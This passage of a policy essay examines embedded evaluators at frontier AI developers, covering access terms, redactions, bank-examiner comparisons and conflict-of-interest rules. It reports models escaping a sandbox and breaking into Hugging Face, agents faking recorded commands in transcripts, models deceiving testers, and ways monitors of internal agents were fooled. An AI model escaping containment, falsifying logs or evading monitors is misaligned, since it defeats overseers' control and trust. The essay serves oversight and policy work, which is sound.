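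*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI, gives an example. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal activity. Yet in July 2026, models in internal testing escaped from their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring missed this because the monitors that read a model's written reasoning weren't running on those tests. An outsider who saw only the 0.1% figure would have had little reason to worry.

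An evaluator working inside a developer can look for such gaps directly. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Changing a single setting disguised where an agent's activity came from, which could hide it from the monitors. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also caused the monitors to miss "subagents", the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when METR warned them about the attack.

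Evaluators also can't easily judge training from the final model. A model saved halfway through training may deceive its testers, and the deception may vanish from later versions, either because training removed it or because the model learned to hide it. Someone who tests only the final version won't know there was deception to investigate. Even a developer's own tests can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

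Developers may also show more to evaluators who work on site. Remote access requires passwords that thieves can steal, but on site a developer can let evaluators read its most sensitive records on a company laptop in a locked room. The European Central Bank's inspectors work similarly, with read-only access to a bank's systems.

Working on site doesn't guarantee good evidence, though. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they needed six days instead of the planned two. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had faked some of the recorded commands and results in roughly 7% of the transcripts. There was so much to read that the investigators used AI agents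 for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000, and these agents were often unreliable.

### Which design choices protect independence?

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices.

| Choice | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three at a minimum |
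| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with the developer's own risk assessors |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer agrees, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Scheduled and event-based reviews until continuous ones are feasible |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
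| Disclosure | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | None, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee first, then the board, then government as a last resort |

The arrangements that best protect evaluators' independence take decisions away from the developer. A developer that decides when reviews happen can invite evaluators in when it expects good results. Unannounced visits prevent this and give the developer less chance to prepare, but they are awkward to arrange when every visitor needs security clearance and a managed laptop. Keeping evaluators on site continuously has much of the same effect, since they are already there when something goes wrong.

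Control over what evaluators see is harder to take away from the developer, because evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know about. The paper proposes letting evaluators request anything and making the developer give a reason for each refusal. A written refusal is itself useful evidence, particularly if the evaluator may publish it. Staff can still stay silent or move a sensitive conversation to a channel that evaluators can't see, which is one reason to compare what people say with what the systems record.

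Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive information, but not unwelcome findings, from what an evaluator discloses. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions.

The paper also makes a suggestion that would undo much of this. An exit clause could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. A developer with that clause wouldn't need to remove anything from a bad report, because it could block the whole report. The clause might be acceptable if it persuades a reluctant company to try a first pilot, but it should not apply to any evaluation that a law treats as proof of safety.

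The longer evaluators share an office with the people they assess, the more they learn, but the more likely they are to adopt their hosts' assumptions and lose their independence. Charnock and colleagues accept this risk because developers' systems change so fast that a report can be out of date within months. They would manage it with periodic reviews by the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer.

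The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, goes further than the GovAI paper in some respects. It would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developer, a test Accenture would fail at Anthropic. Its other conditions include direct access to the developer's board, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would also limit the time for redactions, so that a developer couldn't bury a finding by taking months to review it.

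Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that could be hired as evaluators, so they would benefit if embedding became standard. But most of their conditions would make evaluators less welcome to developers, and the letter says embedding should complement broader outside oversight, not replace it.

### Who controls what at Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms on which evaluators work with developers have changed quickly. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of remote access for its own tests. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version.

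METR had more freedom in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could remove non-public information about itself. Each could also leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing, as long as it left before approving any of that information for publication.

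Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

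OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's own description supports him, since the company says it offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

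| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Developer's power over the report | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, and the model through a remote connection | Anthropic could edit the text, subject to METR's approval | After a short test period |
| METR's four-company pilot | Each company's most capable internal models, and answers about how it uses and monitors AI | Companies could remove any non-public information | A company could leave silently |
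| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, and removals only in set categories | Ongoing, for as long as Anthropic allows it |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can ask for removals and must confirm what staff said | After four months |

Apollo's six-person team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because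 a finding is unfavourable.

Another, more restrictive rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If it can't get the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

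A fair argument for the rule is that employees get things wrong, and a casual remark shouldn't appear in print as an established fact. But candid conversation is one of the main things evaluators gain by working on site, and OpenAI controls both the confirmation and much of the evidence that could replace it. A better rule might let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account if it labelled the account as unconfirmed and gave OpenAI space to reply.

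METR's agreement with OpenAI gives METR more control over method than over scope. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.

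Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. It will use its tools for studying the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also likens this to contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as independent oversight.

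As the previous section explained, overlap between evaluators exposes leniency, but OpenAI has given each of its four partners a different focus. Apollo and METR will both study misbehaviour during training, so their findings can be compared to some extent. For most of the other questions, if one evaluator is too generous, nobody else will have looked at the same evidence.

### What METR published, and what Anthropic removed

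METR's record suggests that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise its report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original.

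The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was harsher. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

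METR published this review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, but did the work under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This reflects well on both organisations, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR found a model too dangerous to release, because in each of these reviews METR agreed that the overall risk was low.

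On 5 November, METR published two more reports. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

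METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had said publicly and privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a best guess only slightly under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No one could have learned this by testing a released model, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

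Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

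Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason may be sincere, since a company that worries about a race has grounds not to publish material that would speed up its rivals, and those rivals would pay a lot for it. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason, and a reader can't tell which motive is at work.

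The evaluators' main safeguard against this problem is the right to disclose redactions. It stops a developer from quietly turning a critical report into a favourable one, because METR can warn readers that its conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. But it doesn't let anyone check whether METR interpreted that evidence well. That matters here because METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read the full version and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. This would expose Anthropic's secrets to a few more people but not to its competitors.

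METR's access for the assessment began on 12 August, before Anthropic announced its narrow categories in October, so the assessment doesn't yet test them. Anthropic could remove any non-public information and refuse individual requests, although METR said it received more access than it had expected. If a later report on the same subject is also missing most of its evidence, the new categories will have proved less narrow than they sound.

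Readers can see that a passage has been redacted, but not that an evaluator has held back a criticism. METR was unusually frank about this in its Frontier Risk Report, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

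Any careful author drops weak claims, but METR linked these decisions to its need for goodwill. That is worrying because no contract term on publication or redaction can remove that need. METR's published criticism shows that the pressure hasn't silenced it, but not how much more it would have said if Anthropic had been unable to turn it away.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The US nuclear regulator also stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

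Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls the comparison of METR to bank examiners a "malicious lie". Bank examiners work for the government, and their findings can lead to prosecutions, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and too closely tied to Anthropic by friendships, sources of funding and the free model use that METR accepts from developers. Gyges suspects that Anthropic is offering a weak check to avoid a strong one.

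The accusation of lying goes beyond the evidence. Amodei said only that embedding had a precedent in banking, and METR has said that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Gyges was also writing in mid-September, before Anthropic had published its terms and before METR's most critical reviews, which don't read like the work of people protecting their friends. But the central objection is correct, because an evaluator that the developer can send away is not a regulator, however good METR's work is.

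The banking comparison has another weakness, which matters more for designing a regulatory market. Embedded bank examiners have deferred to the banks even though they have legal powers.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up and softened their views to reach consensus. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Beim recommended hiring people willing to challenge both the banks and their own colleagues.

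The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 and assigned her to the team supervising the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. It denied her account and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court later threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

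Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported the story in 2014. In one recording, made after a meeting about a Goldman deal that troubled the examiners, a Fed employee worries that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information. The Fed had the legal power to demand that information, yet its employee had much the same concern as METR did when it wrote about its need for good relationships with developers.

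This suggests that legal powers are necessary but don't change behaviour if using them feels hostile. Using them routinely would help. If an AI regulator demanded certain records from every developer each month, a demand wouldn't signal distrust or damage goodwill.

METR publishes its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. US law keeps most of bank examiners' findings confidential, partly to avoid panics among depositors, so outsiders rarely learn that an examiner has been too lenient until a bank fails. Readers can at least compare the tone and reasoning of METR's reports over time. A private regulator with an examiner's legal powers and METR's right to publish would be stronger than either.

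### Rotation, off-site review and escalation

The usual remedy for overfamiliarity is to rotate evaluators after a fixed period. The best evidence comes from accounting, where Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese companies whose lead auditors had to step down after a set number of years. Auditors required more corrections to the companies' accounts in the departing auditor's last year and in the new auditor's first. The new auditor brought a fresh view, and the departing one presumably didn't want a successor to find mistakes.

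But rotation has limits. It didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat while plants chose and paid their auditors. If capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee thought, rotating staff every few years is too slow to prevent it. Segarra's case suggests that a newcomer may notice a problem but lack the standing to get colleagues to accept it.

Rotation would strain today's evaluators too. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic every year, it would run out of new people from its staff of 35 in less than six years, even if all of them were qualified and none were needed at OpenAI. Each new team would also have to learn Anthropic's systems. Replacing two of the six every few months instead would keep some knowledge in the team while bringing in people who hadn't yet made friends at Anthropic.

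In off-site review, the embedded team gathers the evidence, and colleagues who have never worked at the developer decide what it means. This costs less, and the off-site colleagues would be less swayed by office friendships. At one rating agency, the monitoring team was more accurate than the issuing team, which offers some support for separating the roles.

They would still work for an organisation that wants to be invited back. METR's decisions to offer companies a silent exit and to contest few redactions were about the organisation's relationships, not one employee's friendships. A different organisation would be a better reviewer, particularly if it had no agreement with the developer to protect. With so few evaluators, such a reviewer may be hard to find, though a university or a government institute might be able to do it.

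If an evaluator finds something serious and the developer does nothing, Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to answer for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. All of these belong to the developer, though some may be more willing than its managers to accept a costly delay. The evaluator would go to a government body only in particularly serious cases, after these routes had failed.

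For an urgent danger, that order is too slow. If an evaluator found that an internal agent could copy itself outside the company, a board meeting three weeks later would be little use. The contract could list a few findings that the evaluator must report to the government and the board at the same time. Making the report compulsory would also protect the relationship, because the evaluator wouldn't be choosing to inform on its host. The contract would have to exempt these reports from confidentiality terms, and the government would need an office able to understand and act on them.

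None of these remedies stops a developer from ending the arrangement, but a law modelled on American meat inspection could. An American plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there, so a company that threw out its inspector would shut down its own production. A law could similarly forbid a developer from training its most capable models, or using them internally, without an embedded regulator. Removing a regulator that criticised it would then hurt the developer more than keeping it. The law would need to provide a quick replacement if a regulator walked out or lost its licence, because otherwise one small organisation could stop a developer's work.

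## What rules should govern jobs, shares and friendships between evaluators and developers?

A law could stop a developer from dismissing its regulator, but the developer could still hire the regulator's best people. An inspector who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to judge it leniently, even if it offers nothing during the inspection. So does an inspector who owns its shares or is married to an employee.

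Evaluators have begun to write rules about personal and financial ties to developers, mostly by asking people to disclose them. Disclosure is easy, but it helps little when readers can't see the evidence behind a report. Research on inspectors in other fields suggests that job discussions between evaluators and developers, in particular, need a stricter rule. Banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave too few people able to do the work.

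### A small field

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that the industry usually explains these ties by saying that AI research has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging models. Evaluators recruit such people, and METR, for example, advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies.

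The same people also move among evaluators, funders and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces several of these careers. Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, has been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and has directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator, and co-founded a company that insures AI.

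Social ties overlap with professional ones. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also said it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

Financial and personal ties to a developer can bias an evaluation even if nobody offers a bribe, because evaluators make many small judgments that are hard to check, such as how many more hours to spend attacking a safeguard or whether to call a risk "plausible" or "likely". When evidence has several reasonable interpretations, as much of it did at Anthropic, an evaluator could always lean slightly toward the one that most favors the developer without noticing.

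An evaluator can have a lot of money at stake in a report. Suppose a friendly report raises an evaluator's chance of a job at the developer by ten percentage points, and the job would pay $500,000 a year more for four years. The friendly report is then worth an average of $200,000 to the evaluator. An evaluator who kept $3 million of the developer's shares would lose $150,000 if a harsh report lowered the price by 5%, and the household would lose the same amount if a spouse owned the shares.

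Shares can also give a developer power over former staff. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. An evaluator bound by such an agreement couldn't honestly review the company.

### What inspectors do before they change jobs

Credit analysts often leave rating agencies to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. They didn't do the same for the other companies they covered, so general leniency can't explain the result. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings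 had become less informative, which is evidence against the possibility that the analysts rated these companies highly and wanted to join them for the same good reasons.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a similar pattern among US patent examiners, many of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. Examiners were roughly ten percentage points more likely to grant patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest when firms were hiring. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

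The second study is more worrying for AI. If inspectors favour only the company that eventually hires them, a government can look for suspicious cases by tracking those who change jobs. But inspectors who favour every possible employer may be lenient even if they never move, so a government that tracks only job changes would miss them.

On a rival view, people who want industry jobs work harder because being tough shows employers their skill. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, using the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers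 who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues, although the pattern didn't hold for every group of lawyers. The study of US bank examiners described earlier found no sign that the examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

These results probably differ because the employers wanted different things. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to build a strong case, and it may gain business from tough enforcement. A company seeking a better credit rating gains directly from a lenient analyst.

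An AI developer's safety team wants people who are good at breaking models, so an evaluator hoping to join has good reason to find flaws. But the developer would rather hear about those flaws privately than in a report that regulators and customers will see. An ambitious evaluator might therefore search hard for flaws but describe them mildly in the published conclusions. No study has tested this on AI evaluators, but these incentives suggest that a long list of discovered bugs isn't good evidence of independence. Comparing what the evaluator told the developer with what it told the public would be a better check.

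All three studies follow people who leave for industry. People who arrive from industry raise a different problem, because they may be loyal to old colleagues, resentful of old bosses, or reluctant to criticise systems they helped to build. However, they also know from experience where to look for faults in a developer's systems.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard called *AEF-1* that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the standard's early adopters. Evaluators therefore had a large part in writing their own conflict rules.

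The most detailed criticism is in a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). It quotes the standard, which requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The standard's checklist includes the question of whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

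Bak-Coleman argues that these questions leave out ties that other fields treat as routine conflicts. The table lists some of them beside stricter rules. He makes the comparisons with the scientific journal PNAS and heart medicine, and the one with US officials is based on federal law.

| Tie | AEF-1, on Bak-Coleman's reading | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting work | No specific question | PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant |
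| Talks about a future job | No specific question | US officials must generally stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure only | Experts tied to a competing drug maker can discuss US heart guidelines but can't vote on the recommendations affected |

His criticism applies more to the checklist than to the standard as a whole, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a job offer or a recent employer. But busy people tend to answer only the questions a checklist asks, and readers may take reassuring answers as proof that no conflict exists.

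#### Job talks and recent jobs

Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though the checklist didn't cover them.

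METR was candid in disclosing this, but the case also shows how little disclosure can achieve. A reader who learns that one evaluator may soon work for Anthropic would want to check that person's judgments against the evidence. But Anthropic had redacted most of METR's key evidence, so the reader can trust the report less without knowing which parts deserve less trust.

METR has a stricter test than the checklist. Its conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his first essay, tells staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and of the person's contribution, and then to ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. I think many reasonable people would trust it materially less if a contributor was negotiating a job with the company under assessment, unless that person's part in the work was very small.

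Two of Bak-Coleman's other examples involve past work for OpenAI. One researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Another consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor to the safety report on its model GPT-4o. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

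These ties are weaker than a pending job offer because, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI had nothing further to give in return. The second tie is closer to reviewing one's own work, though persuasion and mental health are different subjects. A sentence of disclosure would probably have been enough in both cases.

#### Competitors' stakes

Bak-Coleman reads the ban on control by a developer as applying only to the developer under evaluation. On this reading, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares its owner held.

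Bak-Coleman's real example is milder. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he doesn't claim to know whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

A competitor's stake would normally push an evaluator toward harshness, and a harsh report from a company partly owned by a rival is easy to dismiss, even when it is right. The owner might also learn about OpenAI's training methods, which would give OpenAI good reason to limit what the evaluator could see. So the rule should forbid control by any frontier developer and require disclosure of smaller stakes. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter already says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

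#### Family, future access and donors

Bak-Coleman makes up a case to show what the checklist would miss. The founder of a developer gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the developer. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts, though a relationship that blatant would surely fall under the general duty to disclose.

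He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from softening their reports to get invited back. He is right, but no conflict-of-interest policy could fix this while access is voluntary.

The problem of donors is easier to solve. Bak-Coleman complains that the standard allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators don't usually report on their own donors, but a donor who owns part of the company under evaluation could gain or lose from the report.

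METR's ban on gifts from frontier developers' employees, as METR states it, doesn't mention investors. The ban stops a wealthy employee from giving METR $1,000, but may allow a gift of millions from someone who owns far more of the same company. The donors METR thanks include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it.

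This doesn't show that either donor influenced METR. METR has criticised Anthropic harshly, and both donors support many organisations that warn about AI. But METR could publish its main donors' stakes in developers beside their names without losing any experts.

### Too close to effective altruism?

Curi reports that critics in Washington have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties both to the companies they would police and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives also think that existing safety groups are too close to the top developers.

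She gives two examples. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator wasn't married to an OpenAI director while investigating OpenAI. Nothing Curi reports suggests that Christiano was discussing the seat during the investigation, but a rule that covers only current positions wouldn't reveal such talks. A good rule would also cover talks about jobs and board seats, whether the evaluator or their spouse is having them.

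Gyges also describes financial and personal ties that connect METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is the largest funder of non-profit AI work, and he describes its main donors as investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The organisation that METR split off from received money from Coefficient, and several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles there. Gyges concedes that METR has since mostly cut the financial tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it.

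The complaints about ideology and about companies concern opposite biases. An evaluator who believes that AI could kill everyone might exaggerate the danger, while one with friends at Anthropic might play it down. These biases don't necessarily cancel out. Neither stopped METR from agreeing that the current risk of catastrophe was low while criticising Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

Shared beliefs may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. People who joined the field to prevent human extinction will naturally study whether a model could escape its developer's control, and may give less thought to discrimination in hiring or to chatbots that encourage self-harm. They may also find it easy to trust a company whose leaders share their fears. Neither problem would show up on a list of shares and job offers, and asking evaluators to declare their moral beliefs would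 be intrusive and probably useless.

Choosing evaluators from different backgrounds would help more. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. The Forum has some variety, since Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy & Technology as an exception to the pattern of effective altruist ties.

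The government could also look outside the field for evaluators. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such a firm would have fewer friendships with developers' safety teams but more commercial interests. It would still have to learn how frontier models are trained, most likely by hiring people who have worked at a developer.

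Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to oil investors funding a charity that pays for inspections of oil companies. The comparison is unflattering but useful, because it separates the question of whether there is influence from the question of whether the public would believe there is none. But it can't show how much influence there is. His charts connect people and organisations, and in a field this small almost any two can be connected.

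### What each remedy would cost

A regulator has four main ways to deal with a personal conflict of interest. It can disclose the tie, take the person off the case, make the person sell the shares, or impose a waiting period between jobs. Some of these lose the regulator much more expertise than others.

#### Disclosure

Disclosure rules should be broad, because disclosing a tie does not exclude anyone from the work. MIT (2017) advises its researchers to disclose when in doubt, and evaluators could follow the same rule for jobs and consulting in the past four years.

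Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire if people treat disclosure as enough. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

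#### Recusal

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation, but generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay it a fair market rate. Apollo is therefore stricter about its employees' financial interests than about its own. Its four published rules on conflicts don't mention talks about jobs or friendships.

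How much recusal costs depends mostly on how far the rule reaches. Imagine an evaluator with 20 qualified people and five frontier developers, where each person has a 15% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. If people must stay away only from developers they have ties to, about 17 of the 20 can work on each one. If a tie to any of the five rules someone out everywhere, because all five compete, the number left is about

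$$20 \times (1 - 0.15)^5 \approx 9$$

The wider rule would rule out almost half the staff. Ties to competitors matter, but the compromise from heart medicine would exclude fewer people. Someone who used to work at OpenAI could help METR understand Anthropic's monitoring without a say in the final judgment of Anthropic's risk.

If an evaluator or their spouse starts discussing a job with the developer under assessment, the evaluator should report it the same day and leave the assessment entirely. Colleagues should recheck the work that person has already done. Recusal removes one person from one project, usually for a few weeks or months. Developers could make recusals rarer by agreeing not to approach anyone on an embedded team about a job until the report is out.

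#### Selling shares

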